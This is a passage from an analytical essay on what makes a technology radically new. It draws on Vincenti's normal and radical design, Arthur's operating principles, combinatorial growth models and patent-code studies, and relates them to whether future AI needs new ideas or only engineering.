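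The Wrights didn't settle the configuration either. Their airplane had its elevator, the surface that controls climbing and diving, at the front. Louis Blériot and Léon Levavasseur then built monoplanes with the tail at the back. These were faster, which helped make the rear tail the normal arrangement.

### What designers know at the start

Vincenti used these two ideas to define normal design. In normal design, the engineer knows from the outset how the device works, what its customary features are, and that a device designed along these lines will probably do its job. Before the turbojet, designers of aircraft engines assumed that the engine would have pistons and run on a four-stroke gasoline cycle. The cylinders would form a circle if they were cooled by air and straight banks if they were cooled by liquid. The type of valve was also more or less given. The designer's problem, which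 could still be very hard, was to reduce weight or fuel consumption or to increase power.

In radical design, the designer largely doesn't know how the device should be arranged, or even how it works. The designer has never seen such a device and has no reason to assume it will succeed. According to Vincenti, the aim is only to make something that functions "well enough to warrant further development."

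So a design can be radical because the principle is unknown, or because the principle is known but nobody knows how to embody it. Chanute's glider was radical in the second way, since the principle was almost a hundred years old when he built it.

Vincenti acknowledged that the distinction is hard to make at middle levels of novelty, and that normal design can itself involve a good deal of novelty and invention. He kept the distinction because he thought the difference was real enough to be useful for analysis. He restricted his own book to normal design, partly because it makes up by far the largest share of engineering and partly because he didn't want to open "the Pandora's box of technical invention."

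Designers learn what they take for granted, and it can change. In Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?*, Vincenti recalled that his professors in the late 1930s told him categorically that an airplane should be inherently stable, and that nobody asked the students to think about why. An inherently stable airplane returns to steady flight after a gust without any action by the pilot.

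The need for stability had not been obvious earlier. The Wrights' 1903 airplane was unstable, and so were the Sopwith Camel, a successful British fighter of the First World War, and the Curtiss Jenny, on which thousands of Americans learned to fly. In 1921, after two years of flight tests, a research engineer and a test pilot at NACA wrote that pilots generally couldn't tell a stable machine from an unstable one. But flights became longer and more tiring, landings became faster, and pilots had to take their hands off the controls to operate radios. By 1935 the aircraft designer Kelly Johnson wrote that the reasons for stability were "more or less obvious." Decades later these reasons were no longer obvious for fighters, because automatic controls could keep an unstable airplane steady, and an unstable airplane could respond faster.

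This history makes Vincenti's test look more practical. A historian can find out roughly when a type of design became normal by looking up what textbooks taught and what designers assumed in a given year. Finding out whether a principle is new is often harder, since that depends on how one states the principle. But the history also shows that a design can depart from what engineers have learned to take for granted without changing how the device basically works. A deliberately unstable fighter still uses fixed wings for lift and an engine for thrust, as Cayley proposed.

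### Ten years of propeller tests

Vincenti's best illustration of how much work normal design can require is a series of propeller tests by William Durand and Everett Lesley at Stanford University, which Vincenti dates to 1916–1926. Designers knew what a propeller was for, how it worked and what it looked like, but they had no theory for accurately calculating how well a particular propeller would perform. Each section of a blade moves at a different speed and meets the air at a different angle, and the rest of the propeller has already disturbed that air.

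Durand and Lesley dealt with this by measuring. They made models about three feet across that differed systematically in a few features, such as the pitch (roughly, how steeply the blades are angled), the width and outline of the blades, and the shape of their cross-section. The first series had 48 models. They put each one in a wind tunnel, ran it at different speeds, and measured the thrust it produced and the power needed to turn it. The efficiency is the useful power divided by the power supplied:

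efficiency = thrust × V / P

Here V is the speed of the air and P is the power that turns the propeller. For example, a thrust of 1,000 newtons at 50 meters a second is 50 kilowatts of useful power. If the engine supplies 65 kilowatts, the efficiency is 77%.

Vincenti called this method parameter variation. An engineer systematically changes a device's features or operating conditions and records its performance each time. A designer can then use the data to choose a propeller for a particular engine and aircraft, even if nobody can fully explain why one shape performs better than another.

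The models were useful because results from a small propeller carry over to a large one of the same shape. The results depend mainly on the ratio J = V/(nD), which compares how far the aircraft advances in one turn with the propeller's diameter. If a full-size propeller 3 meters across turns 20 times a second at an airspeed of 45 meters a second, then J = 45/(20 × 3) = 0.75. A 1-meter model that turns 30 times a second has the same J at an airspeed of 22.5 meters a second, and its efficiency should be about the same.

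That holds only while other effects stay small. In this example the rotation moves the tips of the large propeller at 188 meters a second and those of the model at only 94. A designer who used the model's results to predict how a full-size propeller would perform at much higher speeds would not foresee the trouble near the speed of sound. Finding it required a theory of airflow or tests at high tip speeds. Systematic testing can thus improve a technology greatly without a theory, but a regularity found in one range of conditions may fail outside it.

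Nor could the tests have produced a jet engine. However many features Durand and Lesley varied, every model they tested was a propeller.

### Where Vincenti and Arthur disagree

Arthur's test concerns the technology and Vincenti's concerns the designers' knowledge, but the two tests usually give the same result in extreme cases. The turbojet used a new principle to propel aircraft, and Whittle had no normal configuration to follow. A slightly lighter piston engine used an existing principle, and its designers could follow the normal configuration.

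The Wrights' airplane was a radical design based on an existing principle. The principle was Cayley's, and Arthur wouldn't call the Wrights the inventors of the aircraft. The design was radical because the Wrights had no accepted arrangement to work from and in 1901 thought they might fail. On the way home from testing that year's glider, Wilbur told his brother that people wouldn't fly for another fifty years.

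A new principle can also require almost no radical design. When Röntgen photographed the bones in his wife's hand, he used a new principle for seeing inside the body, but he needed little more than a photographic plate and the kind of tube that had revealed X-rays, both of which already existed.

A person can therefore think that a future AI system needs no new principle, in Arthur's sense, and still expect years of what Vincenti calls radical design, in which nobody knows what arrangement will succeed. That work is very different from what most people mean by "only engineering."

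Vincenti and Arthur also disagree about how new technologies come about. Vincenti ended his book with a model in which engineering knowledge grows through blind variation and selection. Engineers produce variations, try them, and keep what works. Arthur accepts random variation as an explanation of improvements but not of radical inventions, as his remarks on radar show.

Vincenti called a variation "blind" to the extent that nobody can fully foresee how it will turn out, but he didn't mean that it was random. He compared the engineer to a blind person exploring an unfamiliar alley with a cane, who moves deliberately and learns from each tap but doesn't know where the alley leads. An engineer can also reject a variation without trying it on a real machine, after a calculation or a wind tunnel test. Vincenti called such substitutes "vicarious" trials.

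He used them to explain why the Wrights flew before their French rivals. The French did little theoretical analysis, so they could select among their designs only by trying to fly them, whereas the Wrights could test a wing in a wind tunnel and discard it if it was bad. Vincenti thought that blindness largely persists even as such methods improve, because the easy advances get used up and engineers who work on a mature technology have to look for improvements whose results are again hard to foresee.

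This answers the simplest version of Arthur's objection. Whittle's list of possible engines, from rockets to a ducted fan, can count as a set of variations that he tried in his head. But if a variation is blind whenever its result isn't completely foreseeable, then nearly all research is blind variation, and the model does little to explain where the variations come from. Arthur wanted to explain this, and his account of how Whittle arrived at the candidates explains it better than calling them blind does.

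Vincenti's evidence doesn't settle the matter, because his five main case studies are all of normal design, where Arthur has no objection to variation and selection. His comparison of the Wrights with the French does concern radical design, but both groups already had Cayley's principle. The comparison therefore shows how people searched for a way to embody a principle, not how anyone found the principle itself.

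## The view that every new technology is a combination

A third group of theorists thinks that all new technologies arise, roughly speaking, as combinations of existing ones. Whittle, for example, conceived of the jet engine by combining a gas turbine with the idea of jet propulsion, both of which engineers had already used or studied for other purposes. If these theorists are right, a new operating principle is also a combination of older parts, and an invention is new only because nobody had put those parts together before.

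### Parts instead of genius

Joseph Schumpeter built the idea into his theory of economic development in 1911, although, according to Arthur, the engineer Robert Thurston had made the same point in 1889. Schumpeter argued that economies develop, instead of doing the same things every year, because entrepreneurs carry out new combinations of existing materials and forces. He thought the resulting changes could be large, and remarked that people will never get a railway by adding mail coaches together, however many they use. But steam engines, rails and wagons were all in use in British mines before the first public steam railway opened.

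Schumpeter's combinations included more than technologies. He counted the opening of a new market as a new combination, and he distinguished invention, which creates a technology, from innovation, which introduces it commercially. Teng, an economist at Yale, takes from Schumpeter the question of whether recombination sustains growth or crowds out fundamentally novel ideas. A strict combination theorist would reject the question, because it assumes that some ideas aren't recombinations.

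In the 1920s and 1930s several American writers applied the idea to invention itself. They included the sociologists William Ogburn and S. Colum Gilfillan, the science journalist Waldemar Kaempffert, and Usher. According to Arthur, they were reacting against the belief that radical novelty is the work of great men. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, quote Kaempffert's description of new technologies as "composites of mechanical elements that accumulated as part of the social heritage." Gilfillan, who traced the history of the ship from the floating log onward, saw an important invention as a long accumulation of small details with no clear beginning or end.

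Ogburn's best evidence was a list he and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922 of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. If the parts are available to everyone, someone will eventually combine them, and it matters less who does. But the evidence fits other theories too. Whittle and von Ohain had the same parts available, and they were also working on the same problem, because both knew the limits of the propeller.

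Usher gave the individual a larger role. He based his theory partly on Wolfgang Köhler's experiments, in which chimpanzees sometimes used a nearby stick to get fruit they couldn't reach by hand. The fruit and the stick were both in plain view, but seeing them as parts of one solution was new. Usher described four steps: someone perceives a problem, circumstances bring together everything needed to solve it, an act of insight finds the solution, and a period of critical revision turns it into something people can learn and use. Arthur objected to the theory because the second step may depend on pure chance.

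### The cyclotron and the polymerase chain reaction

The combination view is most persuasive when a famous invention turns out to consist of familiar steps. Ernest Lawrence, for example, wanted to give charged particles very high energies. Any physics student knew that an electric field accelerates charged particles, but reaching those energies in one push would have taken an extremely high voltage. In a German journal, Lawrence noticed Rolf Wideröe's suggestion of sending the particles through a row of tubes, where a fairly low alternating voltage would push them at each gap between tubes.

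Lawrence calculated that the row would be too long to be practical for the energies he wanted. But physics students also knew that a magnetic field makes charged particles travel in circles. Lawrence therefore replaced the row with two hollow, D-shaped containers on either side of a single gap, and used a magnet to bring the particles back to that gap repeatedly. If each crossing gives a particle a push of 1,000 volts, 100 crossings give it as much energy as one push of 100,000 volts.

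So every part was available. The machine also depends on a fact that a list of its parts would leave out. A particle with mass m, charge q and speed v moves through a magnetic field B in a circle of radius r = mv/(qB). The time it takes to complete half a turn is

πr/v = πm/(qB)

In Lawrence's cyclotron, a faster particle follows a larger circle but returns to the gap in the same time, so a voltage that alternates at a fixed rate stays in step with the particle until it approaches the speed of light. This follows from physics that Lawrence's contemporaries already knew, as a combination theorist can point out, but somebody still had to notice that the known physics made this arrangement work.

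Kary Mullis's remark that every step of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) "had been done already" seems to fully support the view that every new technology is a combination. To copy a stretch of DNA, a laboratory heats it until the two strands separate, then cools it so that short pieces called primers attach to the strands, one at each end of the stretch. An enzyme then extends the primers into new strands. People who worked with DNA already knew how to do all of this. Mullis's idea was to repeat the cycle, using the new copies as templates in the next round. Ideally, the number of copies doubles each round, so 30 rounds turn one molecule into about a billion.

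The billionfold multiplication comes from feeding the output of each round into the next, not from any single step. Arthur also points out that Mullis's scheme was easy only for someone with a lot of experience working with DNA. He calls known, reliable operations like these steps "functionalities", and thinks that what inventors have in common is a very large stock of them, not genius.

As with the laser printer, the old parts don't rule out a new principle. PCR probably meets Arthur's criterion, since biologists had previously copied DNA by growing it inside bacteria. The cyclotron is a more doubtful case, because Wideröe had already thought of accelerating particles with many small, well-timed pushes.

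### More pairs than anyone can test

If inventions are combinations, the number of possible inventions should grow very fast. The economist Martin Weitzman based a theory of economic growth on this idea. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares producing ideas to the work of an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones.

Suppose researchers can combine any two ideas. Each of n ideas can be paired with n − 1 others, and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. Ten ideas give 45 pairs, 100 give 4,950, and 1,000 give 499,500. Ten times as many ideas therefore give about a hundred times as many pairs.

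Successful pairs also become ideas that researchers can combine with others. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, gives an example where 1% of pairs are any good. The first 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, and the 6,076 new ones yield about 61 more ideas. Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds, but the sixth round has 1.6 million new pairs to test and the seventh has 153 million.

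If each test costs $1 million, American economic output in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. That would easily cover the sixth round, but less than one-seventh of the pairs in the seventh round. From then on, there are always more untested pairs than anyone can afford to try, so their number hardly matters.

Weitzman's model states this more generally. In the notation of Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, H is the number of new pairs, J is the amount of resources devoted to testing them, and π is the probability that a pair succeeds, which rises with the resources spent on each pair:

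new ideas = H × π(J/H)

When H is very large, each pair gets very little money, and its chance of success is roughly proportional to the amount, so π(J/H) ≈ c × J/H for some constant c. The H pairs together then yield about H × c × J/H = c × J new ideas. For example, suppose that at low levels of spending, every $1 million spent on a pair adds one percentage point to its chance of success. A budget of $1 billion spread over 10,000 pairs gives each a 0.1% chance and yields about 10 successes. The same budget spread over a million pairs gives each a 0.001% chance and again yields about 10.

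Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit to growth lies less in generating ideas than in processing them into usable form, so an economy can stagnate even with plenty of untried combinations. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, let the economy choose how much to spend on research, whereas Weitzman had assumed it spent a fixed share of output. They found that an economy capable of long-run growth may need a minimum stock of capital to achieve it, and that below this threshold it eventually stops growing.

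The model treats ideas as interchangeable, which makes the mathematics possible but leaves out much of what inventors do. In *Knowledge Specialization, Knowledge Brokerage and the Uneven Growth of Technology Domains*, Carnabuci and Bruggeman object that many pairs are useless, such as chicken and ice cream, the standard example, and that people never think of many others. They quote Lee Fleming, who studies invention, as saying that an electrical engineer in the 1940s would probably have stared blankly if asked how the profession used sand and aluminum. Both later became basic materials of semiconductors.

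The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought this kind of blindness was often useful. In a passage quoted in the psychohistory essay, he wrote that sterile combinations don't even occur to the inventor. If so, good inventors avoid most of the testing, and a theory of invention ought to explain how. Weitzman's formula represents all of this by the probability π.

Under the model, "AI needs only engineering" could be true and still discouraging, because researchers might already have every method they need but lack the computing power to find out which ones work together. Christiano's suggestion that people could search over architectures depends on having enough computing power for the search. Faster computers help, but with enough ideas, no computer could search every combination. According to the essay, 266 ideas have about 10⁸⁰ possible combinations of any size, roughly the number of atoms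 in the observable universe.

### Growing an adder from one gate

Weitzman's model counts combinations but contains no actual technologies, whereas Arthur and Wolfgang Polak's simulation contains logic circuits, which turn one set of zeros and ones into another. The standard experiment begins with one kind of component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. If both inputs receive the same signal, the gate reverses it, which is the function NOT. A NAND followed by a NOT computes AND.

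Arthur and Polak gave the computer a list of needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. At each step, the program randomly chose up to 12 components and wired them together. It kept the new circuit if that circuit came closer to meeting some need than the existing circuits did, or if it did the same job more efficiently. The program could then use the circuit as a component in later steps. A circuit didn't have to be perfect to be kept. One circuit for adding 2-bit numbers got two of the three output digits right, and the program later produced a working adder by attaching parts that corrected the third.

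Within 250,000 steps the program had produced a circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers (numbers up to 15), although different runs produced different circuits. When Arthur and Polak shortened the list of needs to those that help with addition, the program produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. More than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ functions have as many inputs and outputs as an 8-bit adder, so the program would have had practically no chance of finding the adder by wiring gates together at random from scratch.

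Then they removed one intermediate need, the full adder, from the shorter list. A full adder adds two digits and a carry, as people do with each column when they add on paper. Without it, the program ran for a million steps and didn't find even a 2-bit adder. Replacing the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size also gave worse results.

An 8-bit adder is a combination of NAND gates and nothing else, but the program reached it only when simpler circuits were worth keeping for their own sake. A technology can therefore be a combination of existing parts and still be out of reach if none of the intermediate steps is useful. Even if AI already has all the parts it needs, that doesn't show that engineers can get from those parts to the finished system.

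The simulation is weaker evidence about how people invent. Arthur and Polak acknowledge that real inventors rarely combine parts at random and are not given a list of needs. The experimenters knew that full adders are useful for building larger adders, so their list already included some of the understanding a human inventor would need. They also found that the process works best when complicated things can be built by repeating simpler ones in a regular pattern. Adders can be built this way, but other technologies may not be.

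### When a combination becomes a component

Keeping every useful combination as a component adds to the number of things an inventor has to search through. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, worked out when the benefit outweighs this drawback. They imagine children who each scoop a fixed number of pieces from a box of Lego. A child who has glued together pieces that often go together, such as wheels and axles, will complete more toys, but one who glues together too many combinations ends up with modules for toys that can't be finished.

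Their smallest example treats the letters a, b, c and d as components and the ten English words they can spell as technologies. Letters can be used in any order and more than once. With one letter drawn at random, a player can make 0.25 words on average, because only one of the four letters makes a word by itself. Adding "ad" as a fifth component raises the average from one draw to 0.8 words, because "ad" by itself can make "ad", "add" and "dad". With two draws the average rises from 1.33 to 2.1, but with three it falls from 4.25 to 4.

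Fink and Teimouri then applied their formula to 38,970 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,363 drug therapies made from 901 drugs. For every combination of up to five components that appears in at least one word, recipe or therapy, they asked whether treating it as a single component would increase the expected number of things people could make.

| | Combinations examined | Combinations that help | Share that help |
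|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 128,413 | 4,426 | 3.4% |
| Recipes | 65,157,341 | 9,839 | 0.015% |
| Drug therapies | 3,130 | 1,381 | 44% |

Of the combinations that helped, 98.7% in language, 96.9% in cooking and 98.6% in drugs were complete words, recipes or therapies rather than fragments. Adding the most helpful pair at each of 20 steps multiplied the number of things people could make by between 2 and 28. Fink and Teimouri take this as quantitative support for the claim that new technologies are combinations of existing ones.

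These percentages overstate the support, because part of the result follows from the set-up. Once a complete therapy counts as a single component, a player can obtain it in one draw, whereas a fragment is useful only with other pieces. In the drug data, about 1,360 of the 1,363 complete therapies in the database counted as helpful combinations.

The data also have no dates, so the tests show that finished technologies would make good components, but not that people used them that way. For example, adding a letter to "ad" gives "dad", but English speakers didn't get the word that way.

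### Two centuries of American patents

Patents have dates and cover real inventions. The United States patent office used about 161,000 codes to classify what is new in each patent. For example, code 505/160 covers using superconductors above 30 kelvin (−243°C) for measuring or testing. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, treated each code as a technology and each distinct set of codes on a patent as a combination, and tracked both from 1790 to 2010.

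Suppose five patents have the codes A, AB, AB, CDE and E, where each letter is one code. If a single code counts as a combination, the patents contain five different codes but four different combinations, because the third patent repeats the second.

Until about 1870, the number of technology codes and the number of combinations of codes both grew along with the number of patents. Growth in codes then slowed sharply, and by the late nineteenth century inventors had used about 150,000 of them. New combinations kept appearing at a steady rate of about 60 for every 100 patents, while the other 40 patents reused an existing combination. The share of patents with only one code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12%. Youn and colleagues conclude that combining existing technologies drives invention almost entirely.

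About 11,000 codes appeared after the late nineteenth century, and the United States granted about 7 million patents between 1900 and 2010. Even if every new code arrived in a separate patent, only roughly one patent in 600 would have introduced a new code.

We can't conclude from patent codes that only one invention in 600 is really new. The law requires the patent office to maintain the codes so that examiners can determine whether an application is novel, and some codes describe a process, others a structure or a function. A new code therefore doesn't require a new operating principle, and an invention that uses a new principle can be filed under old codes. For example, if examiners already had codes for gas turbines and for jet propulsion, they could have recorded Whittle's engine as a new combination of the two.

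The dates also need care, because when the patent office creates a code, it adds the code to all earlier patents that fit. A technology that examiners recognized as distinct only in 1950 may therefore enter the data in 1880, if someone had patented an early version by then. This keeps the classification consistent over time, but it also gives new technologies earlier dates, which may explain some of the slowdown after 1870.

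A patent also usually covers only a component, because the patent office requires each one to cover a single invention. Youn and colleagues mention that the Wright brothers' 1906 patent for a "flying machine" was for a method of controlling one. Its codes describe only what was new in the patent, not everything in the machine. So the data can show that most patented novelty comes from combining kinds of technology that already have a code, but not whether the airplane needed a new principle.

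### How unusual is the combination?

Critics of the combination view can accept all of this evidence and still question whether the label is useful. If every technology is a combination, the label doesn't help to distinguish the jet engine from a slightly lighter piston engine, or Schumpeter's railway from an extra mail coach.

Defenders answer that some combinations are measurably more unusual than others. *The Language of Innovation* counts an innovation as the first time two patent codes appear together. It uses about 7,000 codes, which form about 24.5 million pairs, while the 161,000 American codes form about 13 billion. With such fine categories, a patent can be the first to join two codes without being very different from earlier patents. The number of new combinations therefore depends partly on how finely the codes divide technology.

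*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the American patent study, measures how far apart a patent's codes are. It classifies a combination as narrow if all its codes belong to just one of the office's 474 classes, and as broad otherwise. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes were narrow. The share fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War, then rose from around 1970, back to about 50%. By this measure, American inventors made unusual combinations most often in the postwar decades, which fits the common view of that period as very inventive.

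Carnabuci and Bruggeman apply a similar scale to whole fields, from specialized fields such as mechanical guns and projectors, which recombine closely related ideas, to fields such as coating processes, which draw on unrelated ones. They argue that a field grows faster while it is specializing, because combining related ideas is cheaper and less risky, but that it gradually uses up the available combinations and then needs ideas from elsewhere. This resembles Arthur's account of a technology that improves until it reaches its limits, except that the remedy here is a distant idea, which need not be a new principle.

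These measures give the combination view a way to rank inventions, and anyone who uses the same codes will get the same ranking. Arthur's criterion doesn't guarantee that agreement, since he himself described the cavity magnetron in two ways. But it isn't clear that the rankings match what people mean by a radical invention. The 2014 paper calls the patent on recombinant DNA, a way of joining genetic material from different sources, undeniably a breakthrough, yet 20 of the patent's 24 codes come from the same class. An espresso-making toothbrush, one of the paper's examples of something nobody would want, would combine very distant technologies. Fleming also found that unusual combinations are less successful on average, though their results vary more.

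A measure of distance shows how surprising a combination is to someone who knows the filing system. This surprise is close to Polanyi's idea of a gap that an inventor has to cross, and both come in degrees. The measure doesn't show whether the resulting technology works on a different principle from its predecessors.

### Where the first components come from

If every technology consists of earlier technologies, something has to come first. Arthur and Polak trace radio broadcasting back through transmitters and receivers to the amplifier, which engineers built in 1912 out of the triode, a kind of vacuum tube, and other existing parts. The triode had parts too, but it works because a hot filament in a vacuum gives off electrons and a small voltage can control their flow, an effect nobody created by combining older technologies. In the simulation, the chain ends at the NAND gate, which Arthur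 and Polak supplied.

Arthur and Polak say in a note that all technologies ultimately come from harnessed phenomena, but that people need existing technologies to harness a phenomenon, so in that sense technology still creates itself. In *Does Technology Evolve?* Arthur gives both sources equal standing, saying that new building blocks come from combining old ones and occasionally from capturing a newly discovered phenomenon.

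New phenomena tend to come in groups. Arthur's 2007 paper lists several that scientists came to understand between 1800 and 1875, including induction and electromagnetic radiation, and traces the transformer, electric motor, telephone and eventually radio to them. Engineers in 1800 did not yet understand these effects, and could have kept combining gears, levers and steam valves indefinitely without producing a telephone.

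A more recent case is patent code 505/160, which covers instruments that depend on materials superconducting above 30 kelvin. Nobody knew of such a material until 1986, so nobody could have built these instruments before then from any combination of known parts. Physicists found the first such material by mixing and heating known substances with existing laboratory equipment. The discovery came from a combination, but the effect was not a known part beforehand.

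Anyone who claims that AI needs only new combinations of existing methods is also claiming that the effects a future system will exploit are already known. That could be false even if every component is old, because combining old components can reveal an effect that nobody had seen in any of them.

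## How the verdict depends on level and purpose

If every new technology is a combination, then so are a jet engine, its turbine and each turbine blade, and a combination theorist never has to specify which of them is under discussion. Arthur and Vincenti have to specify the level, because a change can give the blade a new principle or an unfamiliar design without doing the same to the engine.

### One change, two verdicts

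A single change can be both an improvement and an invention, because each component has its own principle. Arthur calls Watt's engine an improvement because the separate condenser did not change the engine's principle. But condensing steam is also a purpose, and Watt did it by leading the steam away to a cold vessel, whereas Newcomen had brought cold water to the steam. Watt's method is arguably a new principle for that task. If so, he also invented a condenser by Arthur's definitions.

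Physicists working on the atomic bomb considered separating the two kinds of uranium by pushing uranium gas through a porous barrier, by using a centrifuge or electromagnets, or by thermal diffusion, in which the lighter kind drifts toward the hotter side of a liquid. Arthur says each method had its own principle. An engineer who switched from the barrier to thermal diffusion would have adopted a new principle for separating uranium, but the bomb would still have worked by a chain reaction.

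A change is radical only relative to a purpose and a level. Purpose and level usually go together, since every component has its own task, but one device can also serve several purposes at the same level. For example, drivers want a gas pedal they can reach, while carmakers want a cheap one.

People rarely say which level they have in mind, and they tend to pick the one where the work was hardest. Arthur remarks that the subproblems of the atomic bomb and powered flight were so difficult that people came to think of solving them as the actual invention. He considers a component, the cavity magnetron, the most important British contribution to radar, because many scientists had already thought of radar itself. A list of great inventions may therefore compare whole systems with parts.

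Performance measurements don't show the level at which a principle is new. McMahon and Draper's *Patterns of Design and Development in Adaptive Design* describes fields in which the overall principle stays largely the same while engineers change subsystems and details. In jet engines, the temperature of the gas entering the turbine rose steadily with each kind of blade and jumped when a new kind arrived. One of their examples is film cooling, in which a thin layer of cooler air protects the vanes that direct hot gas onto the turbine. A sudden gain can therefore come from a new principle in a component while the engine still works as Whittle's did.

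Someone who says that AI needs a new idea also has to say what the idea is needed for. The transformer, for example, could be considered a new way of relating the words in a text but an old kind of network, since it learns by gradient descent.

### How finely to describe a clock

Two people can agree on the purpose and the level and still disagree about whether the principle changed, because one describes the principle in more detail than the other. Arthur says a clock's principle is to count the beats of some stable frequency. A pendulum about a meter long takes two seconds to swing back and forth. The quartz crystal in a typical watch vibrates 32,768 times a second, and a circuit halves that frequency 15 times to get one pulse per second. In a cesium clock, electronics keep an oscillator at the frequency to which cesium atoms respond most strongly, 9,192,631,770 cycles a second, and count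 its cycles.

Whether any of these clocks was an invention depends on the wording of the principle:

| Description of how the clock works | Water clock to pendulum clock | Pendulum clock to quartz clock | Brass pendulum rod to wooden rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows a process that runs at a known rate | Same | Same | Same |
| It counts the beats of a stable frequency | New | Same | Same |
| It counts the beats of a particular kind of oscillator | New | New | Same |
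| It counts the beats of an oscillator made of a particular material | New | New | New |

Every row describes the clocks correctly. Under the first wording, no clock ever invented counts as a new kind, but under the last, changing a pendulum's rod is enough to make one. The step from quartz to cesium gets the same verdicts as the step from pendulum to quartz.

Arthur uses the second wording for clocks but a more detailed one for engines. He says the jet engine uses the phenomenon that throwing mass backward produces a forward push, but a propeller throws air backward too. If he described engines as coarsely as clocks, the turbojet would have the same principle as the piston engine and propeller. The turbojet counts as an invention only because he also mentions the gas turbine and the constant flow of air. That may be the right amount of detail, but it doesn't follow from his criterion.

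One partial remedy is to describe the technology in enough detail to explain the limits that replacing parts cannot remove. A pendulum swings more slowly where gravity is weaker, so a clock that keeps perfect time at the North Pole would lose almost four minutes a day at the equator. "It counts the swings of a pendulum" explains this error, but "it counts the beats of a stable frequency" does not. A brass rod also lengthens in warm weather, and a rise of 10°C slows the clock by about 8 seconds a day, but a wooden rod largely solves that. No rod removes the dependence on gravity, so by this rule the third wording is the right one, and the quartz clock was an invention.

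The argument about propeller tips near the speed of sound has the same form, since it applies to every propeller and not to the turbojet. But the rule still depends on purpose. The owner of a clock that will hang on the same wall for a century can adjust the pendulum once and ignore the variation in gravity. People may also discover the relevant limit only after using a technology for a long time, so the rule may give no answer when it would be most useful.

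### Stating the level

Vincenti's remedy is to state the level along with the verdict. His 1990 book describes a hierarchy that runs from defining a project, through the overall design and the major components, down to narrow problems such as the shape of an airfoil. *Engineering Knowledge, Type of Design, and Level of Hierarchy* (1992) restates the book's ideas to make their structure more explicit. Type of design (normal or radical) and level of hierarchy are separate dimensions, so the first film-cooled vane could be a radical design inside a normal engine.

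4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Ethical issues in engineering design* describes a doctoral study by Anke van Gorp at Delft University of Technology, who chose four real projects that differed in level and in whether the design was normal or radical. The radical projects were an ultralight sustainable car, at a high level, and a lightweight trailer, at a lower level. The normal ones, also at different levels, were a bridge and the piping and equipment for chemical plants. In the normal projects, regulations, codes and standards defined what counted as safe and gave some guidance on trade-offs. The radical teams relied on their own norms, which came from their education and experience.

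This suggests that normal design can be recognized, without stating a principle, by checking whether engineers have standards for that kind of design at that level. Four projects are too few to establish this, and van Gorp found that the standards were partly inconsistent and didn't cover every decision. Some fields may also write few standards even for designs everyone understands.

Stating the level settles the case of Watt, because the two verdicts apply to different levels and can both be true. It doesn't settle the case of the quartz clock, which is an invention under some wordings of the principle but not others, because those verdicts all concern the whole clock. The levels also depend on how someone draws the hierarchy. Arthur admits that real technologies aren't perfectly tree-like, since subsystems interact and link up across levels, so a change may not belong to any single level.

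### Fans and air conditioners

Changes in how parts interact are the subject of Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*. They looked at manufactured products and asked two questions about each change. Do the core concepts of the components change (for instance, the decision to turn a fan with an electric motor)? And do the links between the components change? The answers give four kinds of innovation:

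| | Core concepts stay the same | Core concepts change |
|---|---|---|
| Links stay the same | Incremental: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Modular: digital dialing in place of analog dialing in a telephone |
| Links change | Architectural: a portable fan in place of a ceiling fan | Radical: central air conditioning in place of a ceiling fan |

A portable fan has a blade, a motor and a control system, as a ceiling fan does. The ceiling fan's motor is hidden and insulated to dampen the noise, while the portable fan's motor is in the room with the blade. The portable fan's designer has to balance the size of the motor against the size of the blade and the amount of air it moves, and consider how the weight of a smaller housing affects the blade. Arthur would find no new principle in the portable fan, but Vincenti could call its design at least partly radical, because the designer can no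 longer rely on the customary arrangement.

Henderson and Clark introduced the architectural category because such changes had hurt companies that knew all the parts. In the mid-1970s Xerox, which had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, faced competitors with smaller and more reliable machines. These required little new science or engineering, yet Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive machine and lost half its market share. RCA's engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with such a radio, using technology licensed from RCA.

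Henderson and Clark picked these cases to show what the older categories missed, though they also studied makers of equipment for aligning patterns on semiconductor chips. If the pattern in these cases is general, it is a good reason to separate links from components, because the distinction would explain more than how we name things.

Henderson and Clark's framework still requires choosing a level. They chose the product sold to an end user. For a company that sells motors to fan makers, the motor is the product, and replacing its metal brushes with electronic switching might change both core concepts and links. The fan maker could treat the same change as modular, or ignore it.

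Whether central air conditioning is a radical innovation in fans also depends on the fan's purpose. Henderson and Clark describe a fan as a system for moving air in a room. An air conditioner removes heat from the air, so it replaces the fan only if the purpose is to keep people comfortable in hot weather. If the purpose is just to move air, central air conditioning is a different product.

Henderson and Clark call their distinctions "matters of degree" and say that their matrix isn't meant to divide the world neatly into four quadrants. It can still help two people see where they disagree, because they can discuss the parts separately from the links between them.

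### An adjustable pedal in court

Under American patent law, the verdict depends on predictability rather than on whether an invention uses a new principle. An invention can't be patented if it would have been obvious, when the inventor made it, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a combination of familiar elements by known methods is probably obvious if it only yields predictable results. He accepted that inventions almost necessarily combine things people already know, so the Court needed a way to tell obvious combinations from non-obvious ones.

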